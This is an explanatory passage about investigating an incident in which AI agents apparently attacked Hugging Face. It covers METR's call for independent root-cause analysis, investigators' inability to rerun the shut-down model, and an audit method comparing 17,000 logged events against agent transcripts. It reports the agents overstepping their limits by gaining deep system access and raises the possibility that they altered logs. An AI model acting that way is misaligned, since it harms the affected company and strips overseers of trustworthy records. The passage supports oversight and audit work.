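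Before the investigation began, METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the investigators couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down, and the causes in its training were out of scope. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but couldn't test whether the same model would do it again under different conditions.

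Hugging Face has its own record of the attack. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An auditor could pick 300 of those events at random and look for each one in the transcripts. This would test how much of the attack the transcripts cover, including anything done by agents that never posted on the board. But the agents had gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems, so the auditor would also need to check whether they could have altered the logs.
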